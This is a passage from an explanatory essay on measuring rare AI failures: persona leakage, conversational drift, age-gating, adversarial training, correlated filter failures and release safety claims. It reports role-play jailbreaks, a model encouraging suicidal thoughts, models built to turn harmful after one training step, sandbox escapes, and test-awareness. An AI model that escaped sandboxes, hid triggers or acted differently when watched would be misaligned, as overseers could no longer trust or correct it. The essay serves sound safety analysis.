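The second row resembles what OpenAI saw in training, where mentions grew in about the same proportion with and without the prompt. A developer watching only the ratio would have missed this growth. The share also misleads, because it changes with the personality's popularity even if the model stays the same. In the last row, the share reaches 100% although total mentions have fallen by about two thirds.

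A limit on leakage should therefore apply to the absolute rate. The ratio is still useful for diagnosis, since the concentration in one personality led OpenAI to the reward.

An average is also the right thing to limit for a habit like this, because a stray metaphor does its reader very little harm and nobody gains anything by provoking one. Under a worst-case standard, testers would search for rare prompts that make the model mention goblins, and the first ones they found would be requests for fantasy stories, where goblins belong.

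### A limit for each trait

Those requests are a reason to count only the increase in the behaviour over a model from before the persona training, as with the French stop sign. Some mentions of goblins are relevant, and OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

A 175% rise means "goblin" became 2.75 times as common. Assuming people's requests didn't change, about 64% of the mentions after GPT-5.1's launch would not have occurred at the old rate, compared with 34% for "gremlin".

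Each trait needs its own limit, because the habits that make up a personality can spread separately. An overall score for nerdiness outside the Nerdy personality might have stayed low while one word became much more common. Changing one habit may also affect others that have nothing to do with tone. In October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT, to make its answers shorter and less flattering. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026) reports that average length in a test of health questions fell by about 12%, as intended. But the new version made more factual errors on all six of OpenAI's measures. Its score fell from 27.2 to 22.8 out of 100 on the hardest health questions, and from 51.7 to 48.7 on a mental-health test.

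The update may have changed more than tone, so these results don't prove that brevity caused the errors. But they do show why a developer who adjusts one trait has to measure the others. The choice of baseline also matters, since the new version still made fewer factual errors than the model OpenAI had offered in August. OpenAI's release note gave no comparative results for flattery, the trait the company set out to reduce.

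### Comparing releases over time

Slow growth is hard to see from one release to the next. Suppose a verbal habit starts at 1 answer in 10,000 and becomes 50% more common with each release. An alarm that sounds when the rate doubles between releases will never go off, but after five releases the habit will be 7.6 times as common as at the start.

Comparing neighbouring releases also takes far more data. A developer needs about 780,000 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the first 50% increase at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing the fifth release with the original takes about 16,000 from each.

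Forecasts made before a release have the same weakness. Williams and colleagues, whose simulation replays real conversations with an unreleased model, compared their forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the guess that every misbehaviour would stay equally common. The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed by less. It is therefore better at catching jumps than slow growth, so a misbehaviour that grows slowly can pass every release check.

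The remedy is to save a model that predates the persona training and run it on the same current messages as each new release, with the same judge. Using the same messages separates changes in the model from changes in what people ask. A popular film about goblins would raise both models' rates, while a leak would raise only the new one's. The previous release is a poor baseline on its own because it may already have the behaviour, as GPT-5.4 did.

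After release, software can count a word across all traffic, and a judge can score a random sample for traits like flattery. If the limit is 1 in 10,000, a daily sample of a million answers from a model at the limit will contain about 100 cases, give or take about 10 by chance, so a 50% increase would be noticeable within a day. If a model's answers are used to train its successor, the developer should also count instances of the habit in that training data. A count in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data could have revealed the goblins before anyone used the model.

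Outsiders can roughly estimate how often a product misbehaves by testing it on public conversations. On its alignment blog, OpenAI reports that misbehaviour rates measured on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, predicted real rates across four orders of magnitude. But the margin of error that covered 95% of the predictions was a factor of about 11, too wide to enforce a precise limit.

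### Long conversations

Persona drift is a model's gradual departure from its assigned or usual character during a conversation. Since $x$ includes everything the model has read so far, a model can keep to its persona in the first answer and leave it in the twentieth, which a test made of single questions will miss.

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) notes that the best-known result, that models drift within eight rounds, comes from a 2024 experiment in which Llama 2 talked to itself. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a similar finding from a 2026 study by Robinette and colleagues, in which several kinds of model followed their instructions less well as conversations grew longer. One suggested reason is that the system prompt has less influence as other text accumulates. If so, an instruction that keeps a persona's habits out, like the one OpenAI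 gave Codex, may also weaken in a long session.

The subject of the conversation also matters. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) uses a direction in a model's activations that separates its usual assistant character from hundreds of other roles. Language models played users in conversations of up to 15 turns with three open models. The open models stayed close to the assistant character in coding and writing sessions, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. Their position depended mostly on the user's latest message, so the drift was more a response to what users said than a gradual effect of the conversation's length.

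Whether drift is harmful depends on the new character, and some characters were harmless. But when Lu and colleagues assigned a role in one turn and made a harmful request in the next, models that had moved farther from the assistant persona complied more often, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

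Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, found drift in coding work. They copied a real session at several points and asked each copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. As a control, they asked the same questions after an equal length of meaningless filler. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how assistant-like it was. 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after the filler. The change appeared early in the session and didn't build steadily.

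The two studies conflict less than they seem to because they tested different situations. Lu and colleagues measured activations in short, simulated coding conversations, while Ding and colleagues asked personal questions after hours of real work. The size of the effect in the second study is also uncertain. When Ding and colleagues extended the test to 57 sessions, five judges disagreed even on whether the average shift was towards or away from the assistant character. The judges agreed more on which models drifted most. In a September 2026 extension, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 by almost nothing.

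A product's drift test should therefore use exact rules where it can. One of Ding and colleagues' tests asked for a single command with no introduction, which a program can check, and four Anthropic models broke that rule more often after the real session. The sample also needs long conversations in realistic numbers. The simulation by Williams and colleagues includes them, but the earlier answers in each conversation come from the old model, so it may miss drift that a new model's own answers would cause. (In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve their forecasts.)

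Developers can also limit drift directly. Lu and colleagues did so by activation capping, which changes a layer's activations $h$ only when they fall too far from the assistant end of the axis $v$:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min\big(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0\big)$$

Here $\langle h, v\rangle$ measures how assistant-like the activations are, and $\tau$ is the lowest value allowed. With capping, two of the models gave nearly 60% fewer harmful answers to prompts that used a role to bypass their safety training, and did about as well as before on tests of ability. Without capping, these prompts worked at least 65% of the time, so more than a quarter would still succeed. Capping would also interfere with a persona meant to be unlike the assistant, so it suits conversations where no persona is switched on.

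### When the wrong user gets the persona

For a product that gives a billion responses a day, a leakage rate of $10^{-4}$ means 100,000 stray goblin metaphors a day, which is a reasonable limit for a harmless quirk. If the behaviour is harmful, even a rate of $10^{-7}$ means 100 harmful answers a day, or more than 36,000 a year.

Random samples are of little use at that level because the rule of three requires 30 million clean answers. OpenAI acknowledges that a simulation with a million samples would probably miss such a failure.

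An overall average also doesn't show who receives the harmful answers. Suppose they all go to people in acute distress, who account for one response in 10,000. The rate for those people is then 1 in 1,000, and someone who exchanges 100 messages with the product has about a 10% chance of receiving at least one. The developer should set a separate limit for this group, which amounts to limiting the worst average over a family of user groups. This limit is also much easier to test, because 3,000 answers in realistic conversations of this kind, none of them harmful, would bound the rate at 1 in 1,000.

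The persona determines which groups need their own limit. A character that insults the user may amuse someone who asked for it but hurt someone in a crisis. A character that plays a confident doctor is useful to a novelist or a medical student, but a sick person may act on what it says. All three can send nearly the same request, so a test of the doctor persona should include real health questions as a separate group.

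Even flattery can become harmful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too flattering, and Infobae reports that one user said ChatGPT had supported a decision to stop taking a medicine. A limit of one flattering answer in a hundred might be acceptable when users share a poem, but not when they plan to stop taking a medicine. OpenAI has since begun to test such cases separately, and in October 2025 it published comparisons of two versions of its default model on emotional reliance and mental health.

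### Gating an adult persona

The same sexual content can be acceptable for an adult and harmful to a child, so the provider has to know whether the user is an adult. As discussed earlier, a mode that anyone can unlock by claiming to be an adult offers no protection. OpenAI's plan for an "adult mode" in ChatGPT, announced in October 2025, relied on estimating users' ages instead.

In January 2026, OpenAI introduced a system that estimates whether a ChatGPT user is under 18 from signals such as the account's age and the times of day it is used (The Independent, *ChatGPT will now predict your age*). Users it classifies as minors automatically get a more restricted ChatGPT, and adults it misclassifies can prove their age with an identity document or a selfie. OpenAI had told Fortune (2025) that users whose age was uncertain would also get the under-18 version.

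The system reportedly mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* puts the number of underage users at about 100 million a week, so about 12 million of them could get access. The earlier formula for software that sends requests to one of two models shows how much each part contributes. Suppose the system admits 12% of minors to the adult mode, which answers every request for erotica, and the restricted version answers one in 1,000. The average rate for minors who ask is then 12.1%, and making the restricted version ten times safer lowers it only to 12.0%. Better training of the model would hardly change the total, because nearly all of it comes from minors mistaken for adults. The average also doesn't show how unevenly the errors are spread across users. If the system keeps taking the same 15-year-old for an adult,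 that user gets the adult mode every time, while most others never do.

A stricter gate would misjudge more adults as minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that adults were already ending up in the teenage version and worried about their privacy if they had to prove their age. For erotica, admitting a minor is much more serious than turning away an adult, which argues for a strict cut-off. A provider could also require proof of age from everyone who wants the mode and use the age prediction only as a second check. The leakage would then depend on how often minors get past the identity check, and the provider would have to collect documents from more adults.

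OpenAI has taken neither course so far. In March 2026 it postponed the adult mode indefinitely after its wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed it and staff and investors also objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the mode still had no launch date.

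The same gate now controls a persona for minors. ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026, automatically enrolls every user the system identifies as under 18 and is supposed to avoid romantic language and any suggestion that it has feelings, as Constantin (2026) describes in *ChatGPT for Teens*. These restrictions have to hold across everything a teenager might type, including in long and emotional conversations. The child-safety group Common Sense Media tested the product in October, found that its safeguards didn't work as promised, and called it an unacceptable risk, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*.

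Parents and regulators would need two rates to judge how often teenagers encounter such failures, and OpenAI can measure both. One is the share of minors the gate misses, and the other is how often answers to the minors it catches break the rules. Measuring the first rate requires a sample of users whose ages are known from another source, because the gate's records label every minor it misses as an adult.

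## Choosing a standard for high-stakes deployments

Suppose an AI agent manages a company's servers and may delete data only when an approved ticket calls for it. Tasks with such a ticket are the intended context, so any other deletion is leakage. If the company has no backups, a single unauthorised deletion could ruin it, however low the average rate of leakage.

Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that a powerful AI system could do irreversible damage quickly, so developers need assurance that it will never fail too badly, even rarely or on unfamiliar inputs. Good average performance on the training distribution doesn't provide that assurance.

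Christiano distinguished benign failures, in which a system handles a new situation badly, from malign ones, in which it competently pursues an unintended goal. An agent that deletes the wrong folder because it misread the name fails benignly, while one that deletes logs to hide its actions fails malignly. Christiano thought it was neither necessary nor possible to rule out every benign failure. Dropping that requirement makes the research problem easier, but the company loses its data either way, so it needs protection from both kinds of failure.

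Christiano saw three main routes to good worst-case performance. Adversarial training searches for inputs that cause a catastrophe and trains the model on them. Each further failure may take much longer to find than the last, so testers may run out of time before they find all the failures that could occur in the real world. Verification aims to prove that no input causes a catastrophe, but it requires a precise definition of "catastrophe", and such proofs are very hard for large networks. Transparency means looking inside the model. Christiano reasoned that a model can only do something competently if training has exercised the parts responsible, so a malign failure should depend on parts that researchers can observe on ordinary training data.

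One commenter objected that none of these approaches seemed likely to scale while still providing guarantees. Nobody can be sure that testing has found every failure or that transparency tools reveal every danger. Christiano replied that verification might add little overhead to training if the safety property is easy to satisfy and the model's main task is hard. The commenter agreed that this was possible. But the objection remains reasonable, because the guarantees that researchers have since proved to hold for every prompt cover much narrower properties than "never causes a catastrophe".

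### Redwood's injury filter

Redwood Research tried adversarial training in a project that Christiano had proposed. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used a model to continue fan fiction and treated any new injury to a character as a catastrophe. A classifier read each proposed sentence and rejected it if the estimated chance of an injury was above about 0.2%. Contractors wrote passages with injuries that the classifier missed, and the researchers retrained the classifier on those passages. Later, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements.

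Of 100,033 random passages, 2,447 contained an injury. The final classifier missed two of these, or about one in 37,000 of the passages it accepted, but it had also missed two before any adversarial training. The time contractors needed to find a new failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

A filter that rarely fails on random text can therefore still fail within half an hour of deliberate effort. The contractors had an advantage over ordinary users because they could write both the sentence being judged and the text before it. The filter's low failure rate also depended heavily on its strict threshold, which rejected about a quarter of harmless passages. This didn't make the stories noticeably worse, but that rejection rate would be impractical for most medical or coding products.

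Redwood Research's follow-up, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, says the project "fell well short" of its aim and the original announcement was too positive. In about 40 minutes, one researcher wrote a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies, and the classifier put the chance that it contained an injury at 0.10%. Redwood suspects that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the contractors' style of attack. Redwood doesn't regard the project as evidence that adversarial training can't work, because it retrained the classifier too rarely and mostly on borderline injuries. The classifier was also small, and a modern one would probably understand far more of the passages.

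In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler says that the worst-case and distributional measures loosely match two ways a deceptive model could fail. It could wait to fail until it sees a clear sign that testing is over, and a search for failures might reveal this. Or it could fail at random, so rarely that tests would probably miss it. A claim about a high-stakes deployment therefore needs both measures.

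### Testing for a billion hours

Safety engineers faced the problem of very rare failures long before AI developers did. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a civil aviation requirement of fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

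A system that just meets this requirement fails once in a billion hours on average, or once in about 114,000 years. By the rule of three, it takes three billion hours without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system is at least this reliable. That is about 342,000 years on one machine, or 34 years on 10,000 machines. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, conclude from similar calculations that testing alone cannot establish such low failure rates for systems like flight controls.

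They describe an exception in which a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, so testing to a comparable standard would take about 16 days. Language models can be closer to this case than flight controls are, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once on recorded tasks. But *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) points out that faster testing shifts the doubt to the test equipment and the method for deciding whether each result is correct. For a language model, the doubts would be about whether the simulated tasks look real and whether the judge notices every leak.

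Littlewood and Strigini also ask what a clean test should make someone believe. For a person who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, $t_0$ hours without a failure give

$$\Pr[\text{no failure in the next } t \text{ hours}] = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 1,000 clean hours, this person should put the chance of another 1,000 at 50% and the chance of another million at 0.1%. Anyone who is much more confident must be relying on other evidence, such as a simple design or a method with a good record. Even a good record gives limited assurance. By the same kind of reasoning, the chance of another success after $n$ successes in $n$ attempts is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. If a training recipe had confined a behaviour in ten models out of ten, there would still be a 1 in 12 chance that it would fail in the next.

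### Risk over an agent's many steps

An agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a task, and a leak can happen at any of them. If the chance of a leak is one in a million at each step, it is about one in 1,000 over a task of 1,000 steps.

Other harms happen only if the agent completes several stages in order, such as finding a password, entering another server and copying files from it. Complete successes are rare, so evaluators often test each stage separately, starting the agent from a prepared state. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, study what can be concluded when every one of these tests fails. The answer depends on whether an agent loses its progress after a failed attempt. If it succeeds at each of $k$ stages with a small probability $p$ and makes $B$ attempts in all, its chance of finishing is roughly

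$$Bp^k \;\text{ if each failure sends it back to the start,} \qquad \frac{(Bp)^k}{k!} \;\text{ if it keeps its progress}$$

as long as these values are small. The researchers applied their method to a published record for two early Gemini models, each of which had failed ten times at each of four stages. With 97.5% confidence, that record limits the chance of finishing to 1% for up to 169 attempts if failures erase progress. (A computer-assisted proof extends this to 185.) If the agent keeps its progress, the same record covers only 10 attempts.

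This gap can be dangerous because the record is compatible with a success rate of 8.8% at every stage. An agent that succeeded at that rate and kept its progress between attempts would finish within 169 attempts more than 99.9% of the time. Agents that save notes and files between sessions are probably closer to this case, so wiping an agent's workspace after a failure could strengthen a safety claim.

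The calculation also assumes that no attempt in deployment has a better chance than an attempt from the prepared state, whatever happened earlier. The tests don't check this. Suppose 1% of companies have left an administrator's password in a shared file, and an agent that finds it succeeds at every stage. Tests at randomly chosen companies would show a 1% success rate at each stage. Someone who treated two stages as independent would put the chance of passing both, with one attempt at each, at 0.01%, but the true chance would be 1%.

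### Do safeguards fail independently?

Layers of protection depend on a similar assumption, that their failures are independent. If two filters each miss 1% of harmful actions, and their misses are independent, both miss 0.01% of them. Butler and Finelli analyse an older version of this idea, in which three separately written programs vote on every output. If each program has a one in a million chance of failing on an input, and there is one input a second, the chance of a system failure is about one in 100 million per hour when failures are independent. Without independence, it could be as high as about 1% per hour.

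John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. According to Butler and Finelli, versions failed together much more often than independence predicted. Part of the reason is that programmers make similar mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini add that some inputs are simply harder than others, so an input that defeats one version is more likely to defeat another, even if the programmers never met. If $m_1(x)$ and $m_2(x)$ are the chances that two filters miss a harmful action $x$, and chance errors on the same action are independent, then

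$$\Pr[\text{both miss}] = \mathbb{E}[m_1(x)]\,\mathbb{E}[m_2(x)] + \mathrm{Cov}[m_1(x), m_2(x)]$$

For example, two filters might each miss 0.5% of ordinary harmful actions and 50% of the 1% that are hardest to detect. Each would miss about 1% of harmful actions overall, but both would miss the same action about 0.25% of the time, roughly 25 times as often as if their misses were independent. An attacker who could find the hardest-to-detect actions would get past both filters a quarter of the time.

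Layers are still worth having. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini) reports clear evidence that using several different software versions is somewhat more reliable than using one. The gain should be larger when the layers work in different ways. For example, a filter and a 30-day delay before deletion probably share far fewer blind spots than two filters built from similar language models.

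A developer can avoid assuming that two filters fail independently by testing the second only on harmful actions that got past the first. If the second filter catches all of 300 such actions, its miss rate on them is at most 1% with 95% confidence, and multiplying this by the first filter's miss rate gives an upper bound on the joint miss rate. But if the first filter misses only 1% of harmful actions, collecting those 300 takes about 30,000 harmful test actions. Testing both filters together would take the same number to bound the joint rate at 0.01%, so the method saves little testing.

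### When the model changes

A test result describes only the version of the model that was tested. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that no amount of testing a model's outputs can guarantee how it will behave after even one more training step.

The proof uses the fact that different weights can produce identical outputs. For example, a tiny model that multiplies its input by two weights in turn gives the same result with weights of 1 and 1 as with 100 and 0.01, so no test of the outputs can distinguish the two versions. But one small training step with the same data and learning rate changes the second version's output about 5,000 times as much as the first's. In a large network, this freedom in choosing weights makes it possible to hide forbidden answers that appear only after an update.

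Bakman and colleagues built models, including one based on Llama-3.2-3B, that passed standard tests of jailbreak resistance, privacy and honesty. After one training step on harmless data, the models answered harmful requests, revealed information they were supposed to have forgotten, and lied. The researchers deliberately trained them to do this, so the result doesn't show how often it happens by accident. However, earlier studies had found that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless examples can remove a model's safety training.

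A claim about a model's behaviour should specify the version it covers and lapse when the weights change, even if the change was meant to remove a leak. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse that fault could make the system. Protections outside the model last better. If a server agent has no permission to delete anything without a ticket, neither will a new version of the model.

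### What developers publish

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5, 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

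Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox, and a model could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping, so these percentages don't estimate how often the models break out in ordinary work. They are best for comparing how models behave when they have a strong incentive to escape. The improvement over Mythos 5 is far too large to be chance, but the difference from Opus 5.5 is well within sampling error.

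Estimating a rate in real use would also require knowing how often real tasks offer such a temptation. If one task in 100,000 did, and the model behaved as it had in the test, it would escape in about one task in 3.2 million. But it might behave differently in real use. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

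Results for safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, also refer to very different inputs.

| Result | Inputs behind it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| About 55% fewer blocks for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1 | Early testing in three Claude products | How many attacks get through |
| No evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1 | The attacks that testers tried | How likely the testers were to find one if it existed |
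| 2.05% of hidden instructions succeeded against Fable 5.1 with probes | A trained attacker's attempts on 40 coding scenarios | The success rate in real emails and documents |

Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as its predecessor's. The lower number of blocks can't confirm this, because a filter that blocked nothing would do best on that measure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the company accepted that Fable 5.1's classifiers would block some harmless requests in return for a wider safety margin, which is similar to Redwood's choice of a strict threshold.

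Anthropic uses verbal ratings for the gravest risks. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts, which is close to what a hidden trigger would cause. The report rates the expected harm from unknown cases as "low", but says some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. The September system card rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low because of recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

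In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi complains that such ratings come down to "vibes", although he thinks they usually lead to good decisions. On biological risk, he asks what higher test result would have crossed Anthropic's threshold, which is a reasonable question to ask of any safety claim. A verbal rating may be the honest choice when the evidence is too weak to support a number, but a rating of "low" can't be used to calculate how many failures to expect over a billion tasks.

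### Do regulators name an acceptable rate?

Levy and Perl (2026) argue in *Bounding the Black Box* that regulators have left the same gap. They find no figure for acceptable risk in the EU's AI Act, the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, the Council of Europe's AI convention or China's rules.

The main regulatory texts don't appear to set a level of acceptable risk. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level but doesn't define that level. Its best-known number, $10^{25}$ operations, refers to the amount of computation used to train a model. NIST's framework is voluntary and leaves users to set their own risk tolerance.

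China's supporting standards are a partial exception. A 2024 technical document for generative AI services, TC260-003, requires at least 90% of sampled answers to be acceptable and the service to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. Both thresholds apply to averages over a bank of test questions and are far too lenient for an agent that could destroy a company's data.

Aviation is weaker evidence than Levy and Perl suggest that regulators can set and verify strict numbers. Littlewood and Strigini note that the requirement of $10^{-9}$ per hour excluded software faults. Looking back in 2011, they wrote that aviation demanded a very low failure probability for software and then, because nobody could prove it, accepted some other, insufficient method. Aviation software's excellent safety record is evidence for careful engineering more than for a measured failure rate.

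Levy and Perl propose that a public authority should set the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs, and that statistical tests should check whether a system complies. This usefully separates the value judgement from the measurement. Their testing method covers random variations in inputs but not deliberate attacks, so its certificate would support a distributional claim, not a worst-case one.

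### A decision procedure

A developer can combine these considerations in four steps.

1. Cap the harm that one failure can do. If one cause could set off many failures together, such as an email that a thousand agents read, count them as one.
2. If that harm is bearable, multiply it by the leakage rate and the number of tasks. The result is the expected harm, and a limit on it gives the distributional target.
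3. If no bearable cap exists, set a worst-case target for every input outside the intended context that users or outsiders could make the model read. The more attempts an attacker can make, the lower the target must be.
4. State how far the evidence falls short of the target.

For the second step, let $n$ be the number of tasks a year, $H$ the largest harm from one failure and $L$ the expected harm that the company will accept in a year. The average leakage rate must then satisfy

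$$e \le \frac{L}{nH}$$

The table applies the procedure to the server agent, with invented figures for 10 million tasks a year.

| | Company can restore deleted data | Deletion is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Largest harm from one failure | $1,000 | Loss of the company |
| What the company will accept in a year | $50,000 in expected losses | A 1 in 1,000 chance of this loss |
| Limit on the average leakage rate | 5 in a million | 1 in 10 billion |
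| Clean test tasks needed for 95% confidence | 600,000 | 30 billion |
| Limit on $p(x)$ if attackers make 10,000 attempts a year | None needed if each loss stays small and attacks are few | 1 in 10 million for every input they can reach |

With backups, the company needs a large but feasible test. Without them, it would have to test 3,000 years' worth of tasks just to cover ordinary use, and even that wouldn't establish the limit for attackers. If it ran the same 600,000 clean tasks without backups, its bound on the average rate would be 50,000 times too high, and it would have no bound on the highest $p(x)$.

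Better training is unlikely to close a gap that large in a way anyone could verify. The company would do better to return to the first step and make deletion reversible, for example with backups that the agent can't touch. If that isn't possible, ordinary software can withhold permission to delete until it has checked the ticket. The company then has to show that the software works and that nobody can forge a ticket.

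If neither is possible, the company can keep the agent away from the task or deploy it and disclose the gap. A fair disclosure would give the model version, the 600,000 clean tasks and where they came from, the resulting bound of 5 in a million, the target of 1 in 10 billion, and the fact that nobody has a bound for the worst input. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that when nobody can demonstrate that a requirement has been met, people may accept a weaker one, but should openly treat this as a social and political choice about risk.
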